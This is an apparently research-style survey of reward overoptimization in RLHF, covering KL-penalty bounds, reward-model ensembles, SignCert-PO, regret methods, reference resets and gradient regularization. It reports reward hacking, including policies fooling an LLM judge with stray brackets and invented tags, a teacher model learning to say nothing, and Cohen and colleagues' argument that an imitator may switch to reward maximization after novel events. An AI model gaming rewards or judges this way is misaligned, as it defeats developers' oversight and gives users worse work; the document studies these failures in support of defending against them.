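Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random text and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

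Kwa and colleagues then used a search algorithm, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, to look for token sequences with very high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.2377, and its log-probability under Llama was −1339.70. A policy that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of 13.35 nats. They give its gain in average reward as 0.02571, computed from the rewards 2.2377 and 0.3329.

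However, one percent of the difference between those rewards is 0.0190. 0.02571 is correct if Llama's average reward is −0.3329, so the printed formula is probably missing a minus sign. The formula for the divergence also has a sign error, and gives 13.35 only if the log-probability is entered as a positive number. The conclusion is the same either way. If rewards were normally distributed, a policy with a divergence of 13.35 nats could raise its average reward by about five standard deviations, so the sequence is a very poor way to gain reward.

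These results are mildly reassuring about the reward model's scores, but the bound depends on its errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because true reward and error would otherwise have to cancel in the tail. That inference fails when a reward model gives ordinary scores to disastrous responses, because the errors are then large but can't be detected from the scores.

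Sampling also misses responses that can dominate the exponential moment. Suppose the reference policy gives one response once in a million samples and the reward model overrates it by 20 points. At τ = 1, that response adds about 485 to M, but a sample of 16,000 has less than a 2 percent chance of containing it. The adversarial search looked for high scores, not for responses that are both overrated and reasonably likely, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavier tails. A model with a limited context length has finitely many inputs, so it cannot have a heavy tail and its exponential moment is finite, but that moment may be far too large for the bound to be useful.

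They deliberately produced catastrophic Goodhart by adding to the reward an artificial error that grew very steeply with the number of times "the" appeared in a response. They trained Pythia 1B on this reward with a target divergence of 0.5. Midway through training the text was still reasonable, but it later filled with "the" and the proxy reward passed a billion. They note that the outcome depends on training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

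### What the reference policy has to rule out

The bound depends on the reference policy through both the divergence, which is measured from it, and the exponential moment, which is an average over its responses. At τ = 1, a response overrated by 8 points adds at least 1 to the moment unless its reference probability is below e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000. For the bound to stay small, the reference policy therefore has to make bad responses rarer the more the reward model overrates them, and τ determines how much rarer.

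In fine-tuning, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model learned from human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this undermines the protection, because designers trust the people the model imitates, and the model can behave differently from them in exactly the cases that matter.

Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, and an imitator trained on their data takes it half a percent of the time because it has no evidence to exclude it. KL(people ‖ imitator) is only 0.005, so the imitator looks excellent. A policy identical to the imitator has KL(policy ‖ imitator) = 0, yet KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action the people never take. Training the imitator on human data makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small but places no limit on KL(policy ‖ people).

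Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computable explanation of the human data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One such program imitates people until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximizes reward. Until the event, this program makes the same predictions as one that imitates people forever, so no amount of past data can lower its weight relative to that program. If the switch takes b extra bits of code, the relative weight is at least 2⁻ᵇ.

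After the event, a policy can follow the reward-maximizing program with a total divergence from the imitator of roughly b bits, or 0.69·b nats, no matter how long it spends maximizing reward. More training data helps only because the remaining unprecedented events take longer to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest such description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

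The reward-maximizing behaviour has a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ under the imitator, so it adds more than 1 to the exponential moment in the general bound if the reward model overrates it by more than 0.69·b·τ. A sufficiently large τ would still discourage it, but how large τ must be depends on how simply a program can describe the bad behaviour, not on how rarely people behave that way.

The theorem describes an idealized imitator that no computer can run, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge as the main limitation of their negative result. They therefore ran a test with Mixtral, an open language model. The original Mixtral played a student and also served as the reference. A fine-tuned copy played a teacher, whose reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. Instead of penalizing the teacher's divergence from the reference, they capped the total at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token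 conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Students usually answered silence with silence, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the teacher's KL divergence came from the first few turns, which established the silence. After that, silence was the likely continuation and added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher reached the same pattern less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85 percent.

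With a divergence of 10 nats, a policy can always produce an event that the reference would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they conclude that the imitator makes simple, unhuman behaviour too likely. This is a judgement, since they did not measure how often such conversations occur in the training data.

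Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversations while holding the total divergence fixed, which lowered the divergence per token. Empty replies still became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers watch the total, which is also the quantity in the bound. The experiment does not test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, because empty replies were simple for other reasons, as they point out.

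One proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible explanation of the human data. With high probability, this is never above the true human probability, so limiting the policy's divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the humans. In the worst-case identity, lower reference probabilities make the robust set larger.

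The pessimistic imitator's probabilities can sum to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Earlier work by Cohen and others shows that these requests become rare over time. Cohen and colleagues could not test the idea because no one yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model. They also expect the approach to limit how far a system can surpass the people it imitates.

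### Reward shift and clipped penalties

Exponential moments are hard to estimate, and reward models are usually judged by their average error. A bound from Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, uses this more familiar quantity. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference between a policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward is at most

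√(1 + χ²) × root mean squared error

The error is measured on the prompts and responses used to train the reward model. The χ² divergence is the average squared ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the training probabilities, minus 1. Tang and colleagues call its square root a coverage coefficient because it is large when the policy often produces responses that were rare in the reward model's training data.

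Suppose the flattering answer in the example is worth −5 and the reference policy supplied that data. The root mean squared error is then 0.8 and the coefficient is 1.76, so the true reward is at least 0.63 − 1.76 × 0.8 = −0.78. This bound is nearly as good as the best exponential bound.

This bound stays finite when errors have a heavy tail but a finite variance. But a KL penalty doesn't keep χ² small. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the chance of an extreme reward from one in a billion to 1 percent gives a KL divergence of 0.15 but a coverage coefficient over 300. The policies that Kwa and colleagues construct rely on this difference.

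Tang and colleagues also separate changes in the responses from changes in the prompts, and the coefficient is at most the product of a response factor and a prompt factor. Suppose medical questions make up 1 percent of the reward model's training prompts but 25 percent of the prompts in use. The prompt factor is then 2.6, so even if the policy has not changed, the error can be as large as 2.6 times the root mean squared error. A KL penalty on responses cannot reduce the prompt factor.

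Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare a policy tuned on the proxy with one tuned on the true reward at the same τ. In the example, the two policies earn −0.56 and 0.21. For bounded rewards, they show that this gap is at most a constant times the proxy's root mean squared error under the reference policy, where the constant depends on τ. If n independently trained reward models are right on average, using their mean score shrinks the gap at a rate of 1/√n. They note that this result doesn't cover systematic errors, which all the reward models share.

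Developers also rarely apply the exact penalty. They estimate it from the log-ratio log(π/π0) of sampled responses, and many clip extreme log-ratios to stabilize training. Tang and colleagues show that clipping can change the objective by up to τ times the average amount clipped, and that collecting more samples doesn't remove this difference.

Clipping log-ratios weakens the penalty where the policy has moved furthest. In the three-response example at τ = 1, always giving the flattering answer has a log-ratio of 4.6 and a penalized value of −1.6. If the developer clips log-ratios at 2, that policy's penalized value rises to 1, while the original penalized policy gets 0.40 under the same clipping. A floor computed from clipped values is also too high, because the bound requires the full divergence.

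Tang and colleagues recommend a clipping threshold that balances this distortion against sampling noise. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each and 95 percent confidence, their rule clips about 14 percent of the log-ratios. Clipping may be a sensible way to reduce noise in an estimate of the objective, but the clipped responses include those that the policy favours most strongly over the reference, for which the exact penalty matters most.

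## What experiments show about KL penalties and explicit worst-case rewards

The bounds on true reward depend on errors that developers normally can't observe. Experimenters get around this by using a second reward model in place of human judgement, a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels. The language model then trains on the proxy's scores, while the gold model's scores serve as the true reward.

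### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Gao and co-authors plotted both scores against d, the square root of KL(π‖π0). The proxy score kept rising as training went on. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, and after reinforcement learning it roughly followed

gold score ≈ d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy. The simplest model of reward error doesn't produce a peak. If the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal under π0 and positively correlated, the true reward of the optimal penalized policy would rise in proportion to d without limit. The fall suggests that the proxy becomes less informative in the region that training moves into.

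They also tried adding a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. They cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

The tilting formula makes this result less surprising. Every optimal penalized policy has the form π0·exp(r/τ), so these policies all lie on one curve, and τ only selects a point on it. The penalty's worst-case guarantee still holds, but a developer can get the same protection by stopping unpenalized training in time, if that training moves along roughly the same curve.

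Later experiments confirmed the peak. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts with a light KL penalty. The gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then fell. Over the same run, the rate at which the proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two new summaries was better dropped towards the 50 percent expected from guessing.

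The comparison between KL penalties and early stopping has held up less well. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaFarm. They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, which is the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response. The models reached win rates of 12.8, 21.7 and 44.2 percent without a penalty, and 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 percent with a tuned KL penalty. If the penalty only imitated early stopping, it should have added little to runs that were already stopped early. The evidence is modest because only the middle size has results from more than one run, but the win rate was higher with the penalty at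 all three sizes.

### Penalties that grow faster than KL

Two groups have argued that KL is the wrong divergence to penalize. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a χ² penalty to the KL penalty when fitting a policy directly to human comparisons. With the weights they use, the objective is

E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0) − (τ/2)·χ²(π‖π0)

Setting its derivative to zero shows that, for the optimal policy, the reward equals

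τ·( log(π/π0) + π/π0 )

plus a constant for each prompt. Direct Preference Optimization has only the logarithm, so the change to the method is small. But for a response that the policy makes 100 times as likely as the reference does, the logarithm is 4.6 and the new term is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that their method competes with any policy that the comparison data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

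In the earlier example of plain, detailed and flattering answers, the policy gives the flattering answer 2.8 percent of the time under the combined penalty at τ = 1, compared with 15 percent under the KL penalty alone. If that answer's true reward is −5, the policy's average true reward is −0.01 instead of −0.56. Most of this difference arises because the combined penalty is heavier. Under a KL penalty with τ = 2.53, the policy reaches the same average proxy reward as under the combined penalty, gives the flattering answer 3.1 percent of the time and has an average true reward of −0.03.

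Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalize the χ² divergence between occupancy measures, which also count how often each policy visits each state. They assume that the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let z̃ and z be the two rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and let c be their correlation. Then z̃ equals c·z plus an uncorrelated error with variance 1 − c², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a policy can gain from the error:

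E_π[z] ≥ (1/c)·( E_π[z̃] − √( (1 − c²)·χ² ) )

Unlike the KL floor, this bound can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy without assuming that errors are normal. If the flattering answer is really worth 0 and the other two scores are right, the correlation is 0.68. For the KL-penalized policy at τ = 1, the bound then guarantees that the average true reward rises by at least 0.081 from its starting value of 0.090. The actual rise is 0.092. The true reward in this case lies outside the KL robust set. If the flattering answer is worth −5 instead, the correlation is negative and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

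Laidlaw and co-authors report that their penalty reduced reward hacking better than a KL penalty on actions in four settings, including RLHF. For language models, though, the bound quickly becomes useless as the policy π moves away from π0. The quantity 1 + χ² is the average of π/π0 under π, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least exp(KL). At a KL divergence of 30, which is typical of the peaks in recent experiments, √(1 + χ²) is at least 3.3 million. Keeping √(1 + χ²) below 10 would require a KL divergence under 4.6 for a whole response.

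### Taking the worst case over several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2024) tested the rules described earlier for combining the scores of several reward models. Using the lowest score is an explicit worst case, in which the adversary picks a member of the ensemble separately for each response. The rule that penalizes disagreement is called uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO). Both rules reduced overoptimization in the gold-model design. In reinforcement learning, an ensemble combined with a small KL penalty prevented it.

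Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) observed in *Helping or Herding?* that policies trained with an ensemble of reward models still exploit irrelevant features that every model in the ensemble rewards.

More recent comparisons are less favourable to ensembles. Ono and colleagues compared UWO, using three reward models, with ordinary training using one reward model and a KL penalty. UWO had a lower win rate in all four summarization settings but a higher one in both instruction-following settings. It did worst with Pythia 1B, where it won 6.1 percent of comparisons, compared with 21.0 percent for the single reward model and 15.7 percent for the policy before reinforcement learning. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, but making them the same size did not help.

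### Ignoring updates that the reward model might get backwards

Ono and colleagues look for unreliable scores within a single reward model. Their training algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage, here its score minus the group average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. They argue that the harmful scoring errors are often those that flip the advantage's sign.

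The last layer of a typical reward model computes a weighted sum of features, so a response's score is w·h + b, where h is its list of features. Ono and colleagues let an adversary replace the weights w with any others within a distance ε. If A is a response's advantage and h̄ is the group's average features, the smallest change that flips the sign has length

ℓ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

and the worst case multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/ℓ. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 2, but their features lie at distances 1 and 4 from the average. Their values of ℓ are 2 and 0.5. With ε = 1, the first advantage shrinks to 1 and the second becomes −2, so training now pushes the second response down even though it scored well. The method, SignCert-PO, chooses ε so that a set fraction of each batch is reversed in this way. It keeps the KL penalty and adds almost no computing time.

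Each response faces its own adversary, so this is not the kind of max-min problem that the KL identity describes. The worst cases usually belong to different reward models, so the result is not a lower bound on the policy's true reward. Ono and colleagues show why each response needs its own adversary. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a single adversary cannot lower their sum. If a single adversary attacks the average reward instead, the resulting penalty depends only on the policy's average features and does not separate reliable scores from unreliable ones.

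They compared SignCert-PO with two other remedies as well as the KL penalty. AdvPO uses a pessimistic reward from a region of plausible rewards around one reward model, and BSPO discourages responses unlike those in the reward model's data. The win rates after training, in percent, were:

| Task and model | Before RL | KL penalty only | AdvPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
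| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the 1B and 1.5B policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. Ono and colleagues tuned the KL coefficient over six values, but only for the two smaller policies. On summaries, SignCert-PO beat the tuned KL penalty by 39 points with Pythia 1B but did not beat it with Qwen2.5 1.5B.

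The large gain with Pythia 1B comes mostly from stability. At its best point during training, the KL-penalized policy reached 55.8 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for SignCert-PO, so a developer who could stop at the right time would see a gap of about 6 points. SignCert-PO won by a wide margin whether GPT-4.1 Nano or a third model, Gemma 3 27B, judged the same trained policies, so the ranking did not depend on the judge.

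The baseline also matters. Ackermann and colleagues ran the same summarization task with the same gold model, and their tuned KL penalty reached win rates of 62.2 percent with Pythia 1B and 82.5 percent with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Both are higher than SignCert-PO's results, although the two papers share three authors and the policies started from similar win rates. Training details other than the penalty can apparently change the result by more than the gains reported for most of these methods.

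SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues cut the penalty's coefficient to 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than the penalty alone. It helped most when the proxy was trained on few comparisons, which is when one would expect more of its signs to be wrong.

### Minimizing regret instead of maximizing the worst reward

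Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that worst-case reward is too pessimistic a target. They instead use regret, the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned under the same reward. Their adversary chooses a distribution over reward functions within Wasserstein distance δ of the proxy. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A policy's return depends only on the average reward of each response, so the adversary is in effect choosing among rewards whose differences from the proxy add up to at most δ over the possible responses to a prompt.

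For a given policy, the worst regret is

δ + max over a of { r(a) − δ·π(a) } − E_π[r]

The adversary achieves it by raising the reward of a single high-scoring response that the policy rarely gives. A regret-averse designer worries about missing a response that is better than its score, whereas reward hacking involves choosing one that is worse than its score. The set also contains overrated responses, but they need not determine the worst case.

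With δ = 10, the three-response example gives:

| Criterion | Plain | Detailed | Flattering | True reward if flattering is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst regret | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −2.20 |
| Worst reward, same set | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| KL penalty, τ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | −0.56 |

The criteria in the first two rows do not depend on the reference policy. As δ grows, both lead to choosing evenly among all possible responses, almost all of which are gibberish for a language model. The KL penalty instead leads back to the reference model.

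Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks every response correctly, the policy with the least worst-case regret earns at least as much true reward as the policy with the best worst-case reward. The theorem explains why regret is less pessimistic, but it has little bearing on reward hacking, because when the ranking is correct, choosing the highest-scoring response is best and no hedge is needed. When the top-scoring response is bad, as in the table, the regret criterion can do worse because it relies more on the ranking.

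The practical algorithm adds a bonus to the proxy scores of sampled responses. The bonus is larger for responses with high scores and low probability under the current policy, so it resembles an entropy bonus that favours high-scoring responses. The algorithm still depends on the reference policy because the budget δ grows with KL(π‖π0). Wang and colleagues justify this dependence with the same exponential-moment bound that limits the loss from reward error, applied to the absolute error.

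They trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on prompts from a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. A fine-tuned proxy agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7 percent of pairs. The table gives the highest average gold score that each method reached in 300 updates, measured as an improvement over the initial policy and averaged over five seeds. (PPO and GRPO are the usual algorithms with no robust correction.)

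| Method | Peak gold score | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, growing budget | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Regret, bonus to one response only | 1.17 | 29 |
| UWO ensemble | 1.00 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 42 |
| Mean of ensemble | 0.94 | 33 |
| Worst reward, same kind of set | 0.79 | 33 |

Wang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in every run, so their result doesn't show that regret beats a tuned KL penalty. They also searched 20 combinations of settings for the winning version and describe no comparable search for the other methods, and their ensembles used small reward models of five different kinds. The comparison between regret and worst reward is more informative because both versions used the same training system and budget information. In this experiment, optimizing for the worst case over a badly chosen set of rewards did worse than using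 no robustness method.

Overoptimization was stronger and the methods differed more in performance with a cruder proxy, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6 percent of pairs. The methods performed about equally well with a proxy that agreed on 95.2 percent.

### Whether a smaller ball still optimizes the wrong reward

Wang and colleagues also object to KL control in principle. They argue that limiting the divergence from π0 still means maximizing an imperfect proxy, only over a smaller set of policies. They call KL control a "last-resort hedge" that reduces the damage without fixing the reward, which they prefer to correct directly.

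The worst-case identity shows that this contrast is partly a difference in description, because restricting the policy and optimizing a pessimistic reward can produce the same policy. When a hard limit on KL divergence binds, the best policy is π0·exp(r/τ)/Z for some τ. This policy also maximizes the worst average reward over the fixed KL set for that τ. The pessimistic reward subtracts τ·log(π/π0) from the original reward, which is 2.7 points for the flattering answer at τ = 1.

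But the objection still applies in another form, because the correction contains no information about where the reward model is wrong. In the example where the flattering answer is worth −5, the adversary takes 0.7 points off the detailed answer, whose score was right, and 2.7 points off the flattering answer, whose score was 8 points too high. Every τ then gives a policy that earns less than the reference, even though the policy is called robust. A smaller ball limits the loss, as Wang and colleagues say.

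Their own correction has the same limitation to a lesser degree. They propose setting the initial budget by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model on a small sample. This uses evidence about the proxy's error, but the bonus for each response still depends only on its score and probability. SignCert-PO and ensembles are meant to identify unreliable scores, but they work only to the extent that fragile signs or disagreement reveal actual mistakes.

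### Moving the reference policy during training

A reference reset replaces π0 with the current policy every so many steps, so that the KL penalty then pulls towards a more recent model. In theory this should weaken the protection. If each round of training reached its optimum, the first would give π0·exp(r/τ)/Z, the second would tilt that policy again, and after i rounds the result would be proportional to

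π0·exp( i·r/τ )

This is the policy for a single penalty with coefficient τ/i, as Ackermann and colleagues also show. In the three-response example, two rounds at τ = 1 would raise the probability of the flattering answer from 15 to 72 percent.

In practice the resets helped. On the summarization task, Ackermann and colleagues found these win rates:

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
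| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

In the test on Pythia 1B, lowering the coefficient without resets did not match these results. The benefit therefore has to come from the path that training takes, not from the optimum of the penalized objective, which is the only policy the tilting formula describes. The floor on true reward still holds for the trained policy at any τ, but it falls as the policy moves away from the original π0, so it doesn't explain the improvement either.

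Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the flatness of the reward around the policy. After each reset, the gradient of the proxy reward spiked, then shrank as training settled. As it shrank, small changes to the model's parameters affected the reward less, and the proxy better predicted the gold model's preferences on new responses. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a slight change, such as in formatting, greatly changes the score.

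They therefore also tried penalizing the gradient directly, with no KL term. If J(φ) is the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters φ, they maximize J(φ) − γ·‖∇J(φ)‖². This, too, is a worst case. To first order,

J(φ) − γ·‖∇J(φ)‖² ≈ min over e of { J(φ + e) + ‖e‖²/(4γ) }

as minimizing the right side over e confirms. The adversary here shifts the policy's parameters by e and pays a quadratic price. It never alters the reward, so the method guards against reward errors only if they tend to lie on sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues derive a link between sharpness and proxy error, but for continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and they warn that the method could favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong.

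On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularization scored 18.5, 29.2 and 59.2 percent for the three model sizes, compared with 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 percent for the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of both methods by grid search, so this is fairer than most comparisons with a KL penalty. Resets scored close to the KL penalty, higher at the smallest size and lower at the other two.

### Training with no KL term

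The clearest evidence about what the KL penalty protects against comes from a task with two kinds of reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a fixed rule checked the answer and its format. In the other, a small language model replaced the rule for correctness, comparing each answer with the true one and giving it a score from 1 to 5. The percentages of test problems solved were:

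| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the judge and no penalty, the models learned to fool it with stray brackets and invented formatting tags. For the larger model, this destroyed nearly all its ability to solve the problems, and the KL penalty prevented the collapse. With the rule, the KL penalty brought no benefit and cost the smaller model 8 points. (A coefficient near zero would have matched training without the penalty, so that loss reflects the strength chosen.)

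This pattern supports the view that the penalty hedges against a wrong reward. If it mainly kept training stable, it should have helped under both rewards, but it helped only under the one that was easy to exploit. Its protection was still limited, since it recovered little for the smaller model with the judge.

Developers' choices fit the same distinction. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL term when training on rewards that a program can verify, as DAPO did. Wang and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who found that ordinary PPO with rule-based rewards kept improving without the term. These successes don't show that a penalty is unnecessary with a learned reward model, which makes different kinds of errors. Even with verifiable rewards, Kimi's developers kept the term to stabilize training.

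Fixed rules can fail in other ways. On a harder set of mathematics problems, performance under unpenalized training kept improving on the easiest questions after the first 250 steps but got slightly worse on the hardest. The reward was accurate, so a worst case over rewards does not cover this failure.

A third explanation is that the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model was trained. If so, retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses during training should help, and Ono and colleagues tested this. For Pythia 1B on summaries, retraining raised the win rate of KL-penalized training from 21.0 to 57.6 percent in a single run. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3 percent, only slightly more than SignCert-PO alone. Moving far from the original model was harmful here largely because the reward model had become unreliable there, and retraining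 it on new data let the policy move to some of the same responses safely.
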